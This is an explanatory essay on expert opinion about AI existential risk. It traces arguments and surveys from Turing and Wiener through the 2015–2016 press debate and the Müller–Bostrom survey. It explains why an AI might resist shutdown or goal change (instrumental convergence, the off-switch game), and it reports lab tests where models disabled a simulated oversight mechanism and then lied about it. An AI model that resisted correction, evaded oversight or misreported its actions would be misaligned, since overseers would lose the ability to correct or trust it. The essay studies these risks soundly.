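# Are AI researchers worried about AI risk? The dismissal of safety concerns and the evidence on expert opinion

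## What does it mean to say that AI researchers are not worried?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised it long before any machine could pose it. For decades afterwards, people who repeated the warning were told that the researchers who build AI are not worried. Checking that claim requires knowing what the danger is and what counts as being worried about it.

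Most of the dispute concerns existential risk. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who described it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as a risk of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The definition could therefore also cover outcomes that people survive, such as a world regime that permanently blocks all further progress or a permanent loss of power to machines. The concept's boundaries are still unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed several workable definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

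Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told the experts in his survey that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher standard. A researcher could think AGI is close under one of these definitions and remote under another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, partly on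 the ground that human intelligence is not general either.

Superintelligence is a still higher level of capability. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system tends to act against those intentions, and it can do so without being conscious or hating anyone.

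### The core argument for concern

Developers can end up with a misaligned system in two well-documented ways. First, they may reward a stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, a system may generalize badly even when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

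This kind of failure is funny in a game, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, imagined it in a superintelligent system. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his example, in which people ask the system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

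In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence can in principle serve more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this view, a system could understand its makers' wishes perfectly well and have no goal of fulfilling them. This was his reply to the objection that a system clever enough to do something nobody wanted would also know that nobody wanted it.

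The makers would then want to correct it. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, suggests why the agent might resist. An agent that is still running next year can do more for its goal, so it has a reason to stay switched on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) repeats Russell's shorter version of this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The agent will also do more for its present goal if it still has that goal next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal.

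*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the point into a small mathematical model. A human can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10 and standing idle is worth 0, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Disabling it is worth 10, so a robot that maximizes expected value disables it. The calculation doesn't assume a survival instinct, and the incentive disappears only if the human never makes a mistake.

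The robot could instead be unsure whether its plan is worth +10 or −10, with equal odds. The human can tell which, but still makes one mistake in ten. Going ahead regardless is worth 0 on average, while leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working if it is uncertain about its objective and treats the human's choice as information about it. Building in that uncertainty is a possible remedy for the danger the model illustrates.

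Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the whole case for concern into six claims about the period to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do it.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in ways that matter a great deal.
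5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every step 80% arrives at about 26% for the whole chain, while someone who gives every step 50% arrives at less than 2%. Two people can therefore understand the argument, think no step absurd, and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of about seventeen.

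Thorstad disputes a middle step of the argument. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering everybody. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also gave Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an older language model (a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text). Its answer rejected the tumor plan on moral grounds.

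That is decent evidence against the picture of a machine too literal-minded to understand its instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a system does when nobody is asking it about ethics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to analyze the convergence thesis and found at least some truth in it, but perhaps little predictive use without knowledge of an agent's final goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the ones people worry about.

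A newspaper reader cannot easily adjudicate any of this. Asking what the experts think is a reasonable shortcut.

### The appeal to experts

The shortcut usually takes this form:

1. The people who know a technology best are the best judges of its dangers.
2. The people who know AI best are not worried about existential risk.
3. Therefore the worry is unfounded.

*AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015) quotes a *Popular Science* article with a typical wording of the second premise, that "genuine" AI researchers are "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them".

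"Genuine" is a useful word there, because the premise depends on two unstated factual questions, who counts as an expert and what those experts think. Professors, engineers at AI companies, people who publish conference papers and full-time safety researchers are different groups, and the choice of group partly determines the answer. Once a group is chosen, a survey can find out at least roughly what its members think.

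No opinion survey can test the first premise. It depends on whether skill at building AI brings any skill at foreseeing its effects on the world, and people on both sides doubt that it does. Field, who thinks skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, argues that expertise in developing AI does not necessarily extend to its safety. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, consider the attention to existential risk excessive and object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge.

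The conclusion also goes beyond what the premises support. Researchers might be unworried because they have examined the argument above and found a flaw in it, or because they have never come across it. Their lack of worry counts for a lot if they have found a flaw, but for very little if they don't know the argument, however good they are at their jobs.

Anyone who dismisses AI risk because researchers are not worried is committed to changing their mind if the researchers turn out to be worried. People who warn of AI risk now make the same appeal to expert opinion when they cite eminent researchers who are worried, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so their argument has the same weaknesses.

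### Four meanings of "worried"

Even for a fixed group of experts, the second premise is not definitely true or false until someone defines "worried." People use the word in at least four senses.

The first is giving a catastrophe a substantial probability. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to that wording had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Whether 5% is "substantial" is unclear, since it would be a low chance of rain but a very high chance of a plane crash. Bostrom argues that even a small probability matters when the loss is this large, and that a risk does not become negligible because nobody can quantify it. For someone who cannot tell whether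 a cave has a hungry lion in it, the cave is unsafe even if it turns out to be empty.

Calling the problem important is a different judgment, because importance depends on the stakes and on whether anyone can do something about them, as well as on the odds. In Field's sample of 111 experts, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Those two answers are consistent, since a person can believe that the press exaggerates a danger and that specialists ought to study it.

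"Worried" can also mean that existential risk is a person's greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and reported that only 3% named existential risk. Because the question asked for only one worry, it doesn't measure how much researchers worried about the risks they didn't name. Someone whose greatest health worry is cancer may also be quite frightened of a stroke. The categories also overlap, since a terrorist who uses AI to design a pandemic is a case of misuse and possibly of existential risk too.

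Being worried can also mean supporting action, such as more safety research or restrictions on development, but these are quite different. More safety research has little downside for most AI researchers and pays some of their salaries, while restrictions on development could stop their work. In Field's sample, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, but we cannot infer from this how many would accept a legal limit on what they build. We also cannot infer people's policy views from their estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% might oppose a pause in AI development because they expect less careful developers to carry on regardless, while someone who puts it at 1% might support a pause because they think 1% is far too high.

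### One researcher, five headlines

Take an invented researcher. She gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Her greatest worry is misuse by criminals and governments, which she regards as close to certain and already under way. She thinks the extinction problem important enough to deserve much more safety research, and she opposes a pause, because she believes that safety researchers need the newest systems to study. These views fit together without strain. Here is what a headline writer could do with them:

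| Question | Her answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction from AI? | 10% | AI researcher sees one-in-ten chance of human extinction |
| Is the problem important? | Yes | Take AI risk seriously, says scientist |
| What worries you most about AI? | Misuse | The danger is people, not rogue machines, says AI expert |
| Should there be more safety research? | Yes | Researcher calls for more AI safety funding |
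| Should development pause? | No | AI insider rejects calls for a pause |

All five are accurate. Without misquoting her, one journalist could cite her 10% to show that AI researchers are worried, and another could cite her on misuse and on the pause to show that they are not.

Interviewing more people like her would not help. A thousand researchers with exactly her views would give a median probability of 10%, twice the figure from the AI Impacts question, but none would name existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with the 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues found.

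## How did the field receive the first warnings, from Turing to 2014?

Regular surveys of AI researchers are recent, so the evidence about the field's attitude in earlier decades is mostly what a few prominent people published and what their colleagues wrote in reply.

Alan Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951 about machines that think. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He reasoned that they would not die, could sharpen their wits on each other, and would soon outstrip us, so at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In the other talk, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

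Turing may not have meant these passages as a warning. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, called them "comic-strip stuff", and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines. Gonçalves thinks Turing was serious about the machines but was satirizing intellectuals who feared losing their status to them. On that reading, Turing predicted a loss of control without asking anybody to prevent it, so calling him the first advocate of AI safety would be an exaggeration. His remarks are still good evidence that the idea did not start with people who knew nothing about computers.

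The hostile replies to Turing were mostly about whether a machine could think at all. In 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. A Benedictine monk wrote in to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from him, and the *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not being too serious about machines writing sonnets. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He expected it to appeal most to intellectuals, since they value the power of thinking more than others do. He may have been right about his critics' motives, but that would not show that their conclusion was false.

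### Wiener's argument and Samuel's refutation

The first proper exchange on the subject took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by attacking the popular reassurance that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

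Wiener argued that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they do. An off switch helps only if someone knows in time to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. The machine also carries out its instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win by the games' scoring system while losing the country. Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere efficiently, we need to be certain that the purpose we give the machine is the one "which we really desire".

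That is the alignment problem, stated decades before the field had a name for it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program that learned to beat him, published the refutation four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in the core passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

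Samuel's description of the machine fits Wiener's bottle factory. The factory has no will and uses no magic, and every bottle follows from the owner's instructions, but the owner still goes bankrupt. The description can be completely true without refuting Wiener's conclusion, because Wiener was worried about machines that do what we told them. He did bring up genies, but only because the magic in those stories grants wishes literally. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions is also an important concession, because staying switched on, the standard example of instrumental convergence, is a subsidiary intention.

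"Nothing comes out that has not gone in" is also ambiguous, because Samuel put in the rules for learning checkers but not the moves that beat him. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), in *Fortune*, reported Samuel's explanation that the program won only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to play down the machine's abilities, but it is close to Wiener's explicit premise that a machine need not surpass human intelligence to act faster than humans can supervise it.

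Samuel's objection is stronger against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and wrote that machine dominance was coming "nearer and nearer". Slaves have wishes of their own, but Wiener never explained how a machine would get any, so "it has no will" is a fair answer.

Burck also recorded a more general argument from Samuel, that people must understand intelligence better before they can build a cleverer machine, so their control should grow along with the machine's abilities. Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, perhaps made of artificial neurons that adjust their own connections. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Today's language models, though not copies of the brain, are networks of artificial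 neurons that adjust their connections in training. Their makers understand them much less well than Samuel thought builders would have to.

Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken over, but they were also nowhere near the kind of machine that would test Wiener's argument. Still, Samuel had read the argument and answered it in the journal that had published it. His answer missed the main point, but he did not dismiss Wiener as the wrong sort of person to raise the issue.

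The press also took Wiener seriously, and his predictions made headlines, according to *The Original AI Doomer* from Pessimists Archive, an unsympathetic history newsletter. Burck thought similar warnings by two other writers were one-sided and rested on "supposition and extrapolation", but he added that only fools would not pause over them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, also said that the cliché about computers doing only what programmers tell them had begun to wear thin (Good, 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). His example was a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof relies on the fact that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image, and Good thought it better than what the programmers would have come up with.

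I. J. Good's famous argument appeared in 1965, although Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces a version of it to 1959. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

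Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The first steps of his argument show that improvement could continue, but not that it would speed up. To use invented numbers, if the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total grows without limit. Good's argument depends on something like the second case, which doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

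Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually omit this condition. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists Good among the researchers who raised the danger, but its quotation stops just before the condition, which is the only part of the passage that mentions the danger.

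In 1965 Good was mainly hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

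### Why researchers feared large claims

Good was also wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes his later view that it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Other prominent researchers made similar predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new mathematical theorem. Burck found that Simon still held to this prediction with three years left. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. By the late 1960s the field had a reputation for exaggerated claims. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert set out to defend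 Simon against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He reported in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that people told him not to bother, because others really had made false claims about AI's achievements.

After a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain cut most of its funding for AI research, and the US military's research agency reduced its own in the same decade. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed. In 2013 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that AI had died about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and then could not deliver.

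A warning about superintelligence includes the wild claim that somebody will build it, so it could easily sound like more of the same to a researcher who had spent years living down Simon's predictions. That history is an equally good reason to distrust both anyone's date and a confident statement that nothing will happen for centuries. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, who complained that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI, when the rational position was that nobody could predict it. He liked the answer given by John McCarthy, who named the field, that it would take between five and five hundred years.

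The history of hype also doesn't show whether such a machine would be safe once it existed, but it did give people a reason to keep quiet. Andrew Davison, a robot vision researcher at Imperial College London, took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously from 2006, and introduced his view as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". We can't tell how many others held similar views but didn't say so, which makes silence from this period weak evidence that researchers were unworried.

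### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, did ask the question directly. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. About two dozen researchers took part, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term control. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

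The chairs' interim report that August described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. It suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, and recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

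This is the best evidence that leading researchers in 2009 were, on the whole, not worried. They weren't unanimous. McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called the result "an incredibly dangerous scenario". The short report also gave little of the reasoning behind its skepticism, so it is hard to say whether the panel had found a flaw in Good's argument or just thought the danger was very far off. In *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Russell recalled the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too distant to be of present concern.

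### Yudkowsky's institute and its critics

By then the most persistent warnings came from outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and has no degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, made an early case for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed similar arguments at Oxford and published them in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

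*AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes the usual response to these warnings around 2007 as "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots". This is one blogger's memory, phrased for comic effect, but the kind of reply is recognizable. It is about who holds the view, so someone could give it without knowing what the view is.

In late 2014 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, corrected two apparently common misreadings of the case for worrying about AI in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The first was that the case assumed human-level AI was coming soon. He and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to start early because they thought the safety work would take decades. The second was that the case assumed a machine would wake up and hate us. The concern was that people would die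 as a side effect of a system using all available resources for its goal. Muehlhauser also conceded that these points alone do not establish a serious existential threat, since the technical problem might turn out easier than it looked, or countries might cooperate as they did over the ozone layer.

Ben Goertzel's criticism was much better than the crackpot line. He was trying to build AGI himself and had been the institute's director of research, so he knew the argument well. In a 2010 blog post he criticized what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody there had written down a rigorous argument for it. He granted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about us, but he pointed out that people design and teach the minds they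 build. He thought the way to learn about safety was to build early, limited systems and experiment on them.

The complaint about rigor was fair in 2010, and Carlsmith's six-step version of the case did not appear for another decade. The point about random minds also holds up well, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The proposal to experiment is harder to judge. McAllester agreed with it because he thought the early stages of AGI would be safe and an excellent test bed. But experiments help only if lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones, and studying a system that cannot resist correction tells us little about whether a more capable one would.

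In early 2014, Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why the field still paid so little attention to the risk, though he was not a neutral observer, since he advised a Cambridge center on existential risk. He said the topic had a science-fiction image and a fringe following that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers saw talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their life's work. Others had more immediate problems to solve, and nobody had a technical framework for studying this one. The last two are good reasons to work on something else, but none of the four is a reason to think the danger is small. GiveWell's staff also asked whom else to talk to, and came away with names that included Bostrom and the two chairs of the AAAI panel, Horvitz and Selman.

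## Was it true in 2015 and 2016 that AI researchers were unconcerned?

In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as VentureBeat reported. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had already given similar warnings. None of the three was an AI researcher, so several journalists asked AI researchers what they thought.

The line about "genuine" AI researchers came from Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its author interviewed four people: Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI startup Vicarious. The author chose them for their experience with machine learning and not for their published opinions, which was fair, but drew less careful conclusions. Musk had compared advanced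 AI to a demon, and the author asked how anybody builds a prison for a demon "when demons aren't real". But by the end of the article the researchers were "pondering the question of superintelligence" and considered it a low-priority research topic, which suggests they didn't think it was imaginary.

In Popular Science's print story that March, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in his field worried instead about fear-mongering. He thought it could put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed in an extreme danger to humanity might attack researchers.

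Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said in a profile for the website Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution there and someone might ask how he could be so heartless, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he did expect AI to take people's jobs.

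Ng was making two claims, that the danger is remote ("maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands") and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The second is harder to answer, because in 2015 nobody knew how an advanced AI would work inside, and safety research on the wrong design might have been wasted. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the trouble arrives. He noted that nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with an asteroid due in 2069. He added that companies are already investing heavily in more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without thinking about what people will breathe there. Russell is right about timing, but the asteroid is an easier case because astronomers could measure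 its path, whereas Ng's complaint about AI was that he didn't know where to begin.

The third article, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), was by the writer Ramez Naam. He noted that Gates, Hawking and Musk had not, as far as he knew, done substantial work on AI, and he quoted four "actual AI researchers" who had:

- Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, and that a smart computer will not create its own goals.
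- Michael Littman of Brown University took near-term dangers such as a crash caused by algorithmic traders seriously, but called it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us.
- LeCun remarked that most of the people who asked him about an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers.
- Ng said that most people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to "sentience and consciousness".

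Littman and Ng were rejecting the idea that a machine might "wake up", which misreads the worry about AI risk. Muehlhauser had already corrected that misreading in his World Economic Forum article. LeCun's remark is about the people asking the question. Etzioni's comes closest to addressing the argument, but the worry is about the goals that people give a machine and the subgoals that follow from them, so even if machines don't invent their own final goals, that may not be much comfort.

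At least five of the seven researchers quoted in these articles (LeCun, Bengio, George, Phoenix and Etzioni) signed an open letter the same year, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, including Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so the signatories came from both of the camps the newspapers described.

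A signature is weak evidence of worry about extinction, though, because someone who thought Musk was talking nonsense could sign the letter in good conscience. The letter never mentions extinction. It refers to "potential pitfalls" and enormous benefits, and proposes research ranging from economics and law to computer security.

### Alexander's counter-list

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Naam's article the same month in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that critics kept changing their objection. Once Gates, Hawking, Musk and many academics believed in AI risk, he argued, critics went from saying that only crackpots believed in it to saying that no "real experts in the field" did. These objections may have come from different people, so it isn't certain that anyone changed their argument. Asking what experts believe is also more reasonable than dismissing believers as crackpots,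 because the answer can be checked.

Alexander checked by making his own list. To qualify, AI or machine learning researchers had to be either full professors at good universities with highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists at big companies. They also had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (a runaway improvement in machine intelligence) "and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". He listed ten contemporary researchers, along with Turing and Good. Besides Russell and McAllester, the ten included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

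Alexander's examples are enough to refute the claim that no real expert was worried, but they can't show how many were, because he openly chose people for their opinions. Grace (2017) made the general point in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotes can show that a worry is no longer fringe, but not how widespread it is, unless we also know how many other experts there are and which opinions tend to get published. Naam's four quotes have the same weakness.

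Because of the "and/or", the list also includes people who expected superhuman machines without fearing them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, embraced intelligent robots as our evolutionary heirs. Sutton expected AIs that "will not be under our control" and thought conventional humans would inevitably matter less, although he wanted social and legal mechanisms to make this turn out well. Davison, the robot vision researcher, mostly declined to say whether the change would be good. Only about half of the ten clearly warn of serious danger in the passages Alexander quotes.

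Moravec doesn't clearly support either side. He agreed with the worriers that people would be replaced, but he didn't mind. Readers who do mind can take little comfort from his forecast.

Alexander also found that prominent skeptics thought the risk deserved attention. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal of them, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought, guidelines and "precautionary measures", just as bioethics panels had preceded the wide use of genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also often cited in reassuring headlines, said that fearing a virtual receptionist could lead to a world-conquering machine was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he also thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance was worth time and effort. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem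 and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute behind the open letter, was pleased to find so little controversy (Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*).

This makes the two sides sound closer than they were. Asked about losing control of AI, Horvitz also said "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", which The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted with Gates's fears. And the field already consisted of roughly a few bright people. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, a couple of newer organizations, and a $10 million gift from Musk. A skeptic could endorse work on that scale without conceding much. Alexander acknowledged serious differences over how soon to act. He traced them to whether AI might improve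 so fast that people would have to prepare beforehand, and he doubted that most researchers with opinions on the subject understood that possibility.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Alexander also cited a survey, which was better evidence than a second list. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a considerably more demanding level of ability. Respondents then had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

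| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe | Mean chance of any bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% | 21% |
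| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom summarized the bottom row as experts putting the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But 115 of the 170 responses came from the conference groups. Müller had organized the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the AGI meetings. People who attend AGI meetings in Oxford are not a random sample of AI researchers. Alexander acknowledged the bias two years after citing the survey, when he wrote on Slate Star Codex that it had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences".

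If we drop the conferences and weight the other two groups by size, the mean chance of existential catastrophe falls from 18% to about 7%. Most of the people at the AGI meetings also did technical work, so the gap probably reflects their interest in AGI more than any lack of engineering experience. Even 7% is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers were unconcerned.

These figures are average probabilities, so a mean of 18% does not mean that 18% of experts expected a catastrophe. It could come from a hundred people who all answered 18%, or from 18 who answered 100% and 82 who answered 0%.

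A worse problem is nonresponse bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Only 55 of about 350 people in the Greek and most-cited groups replied. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked Simon's predictions, refused to take part, though he was a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many other skeptics declined for the same reasons, the survey underrepresented their views.

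Müller and Bostrom checked whether nonrespondents held different views by picking 28 of them and urging them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did, and the one from the philosophy conference gave mixed results. Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the idea that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle the question. The 25 who still did not reply may well have been the ones who agreed with Dreyfus.

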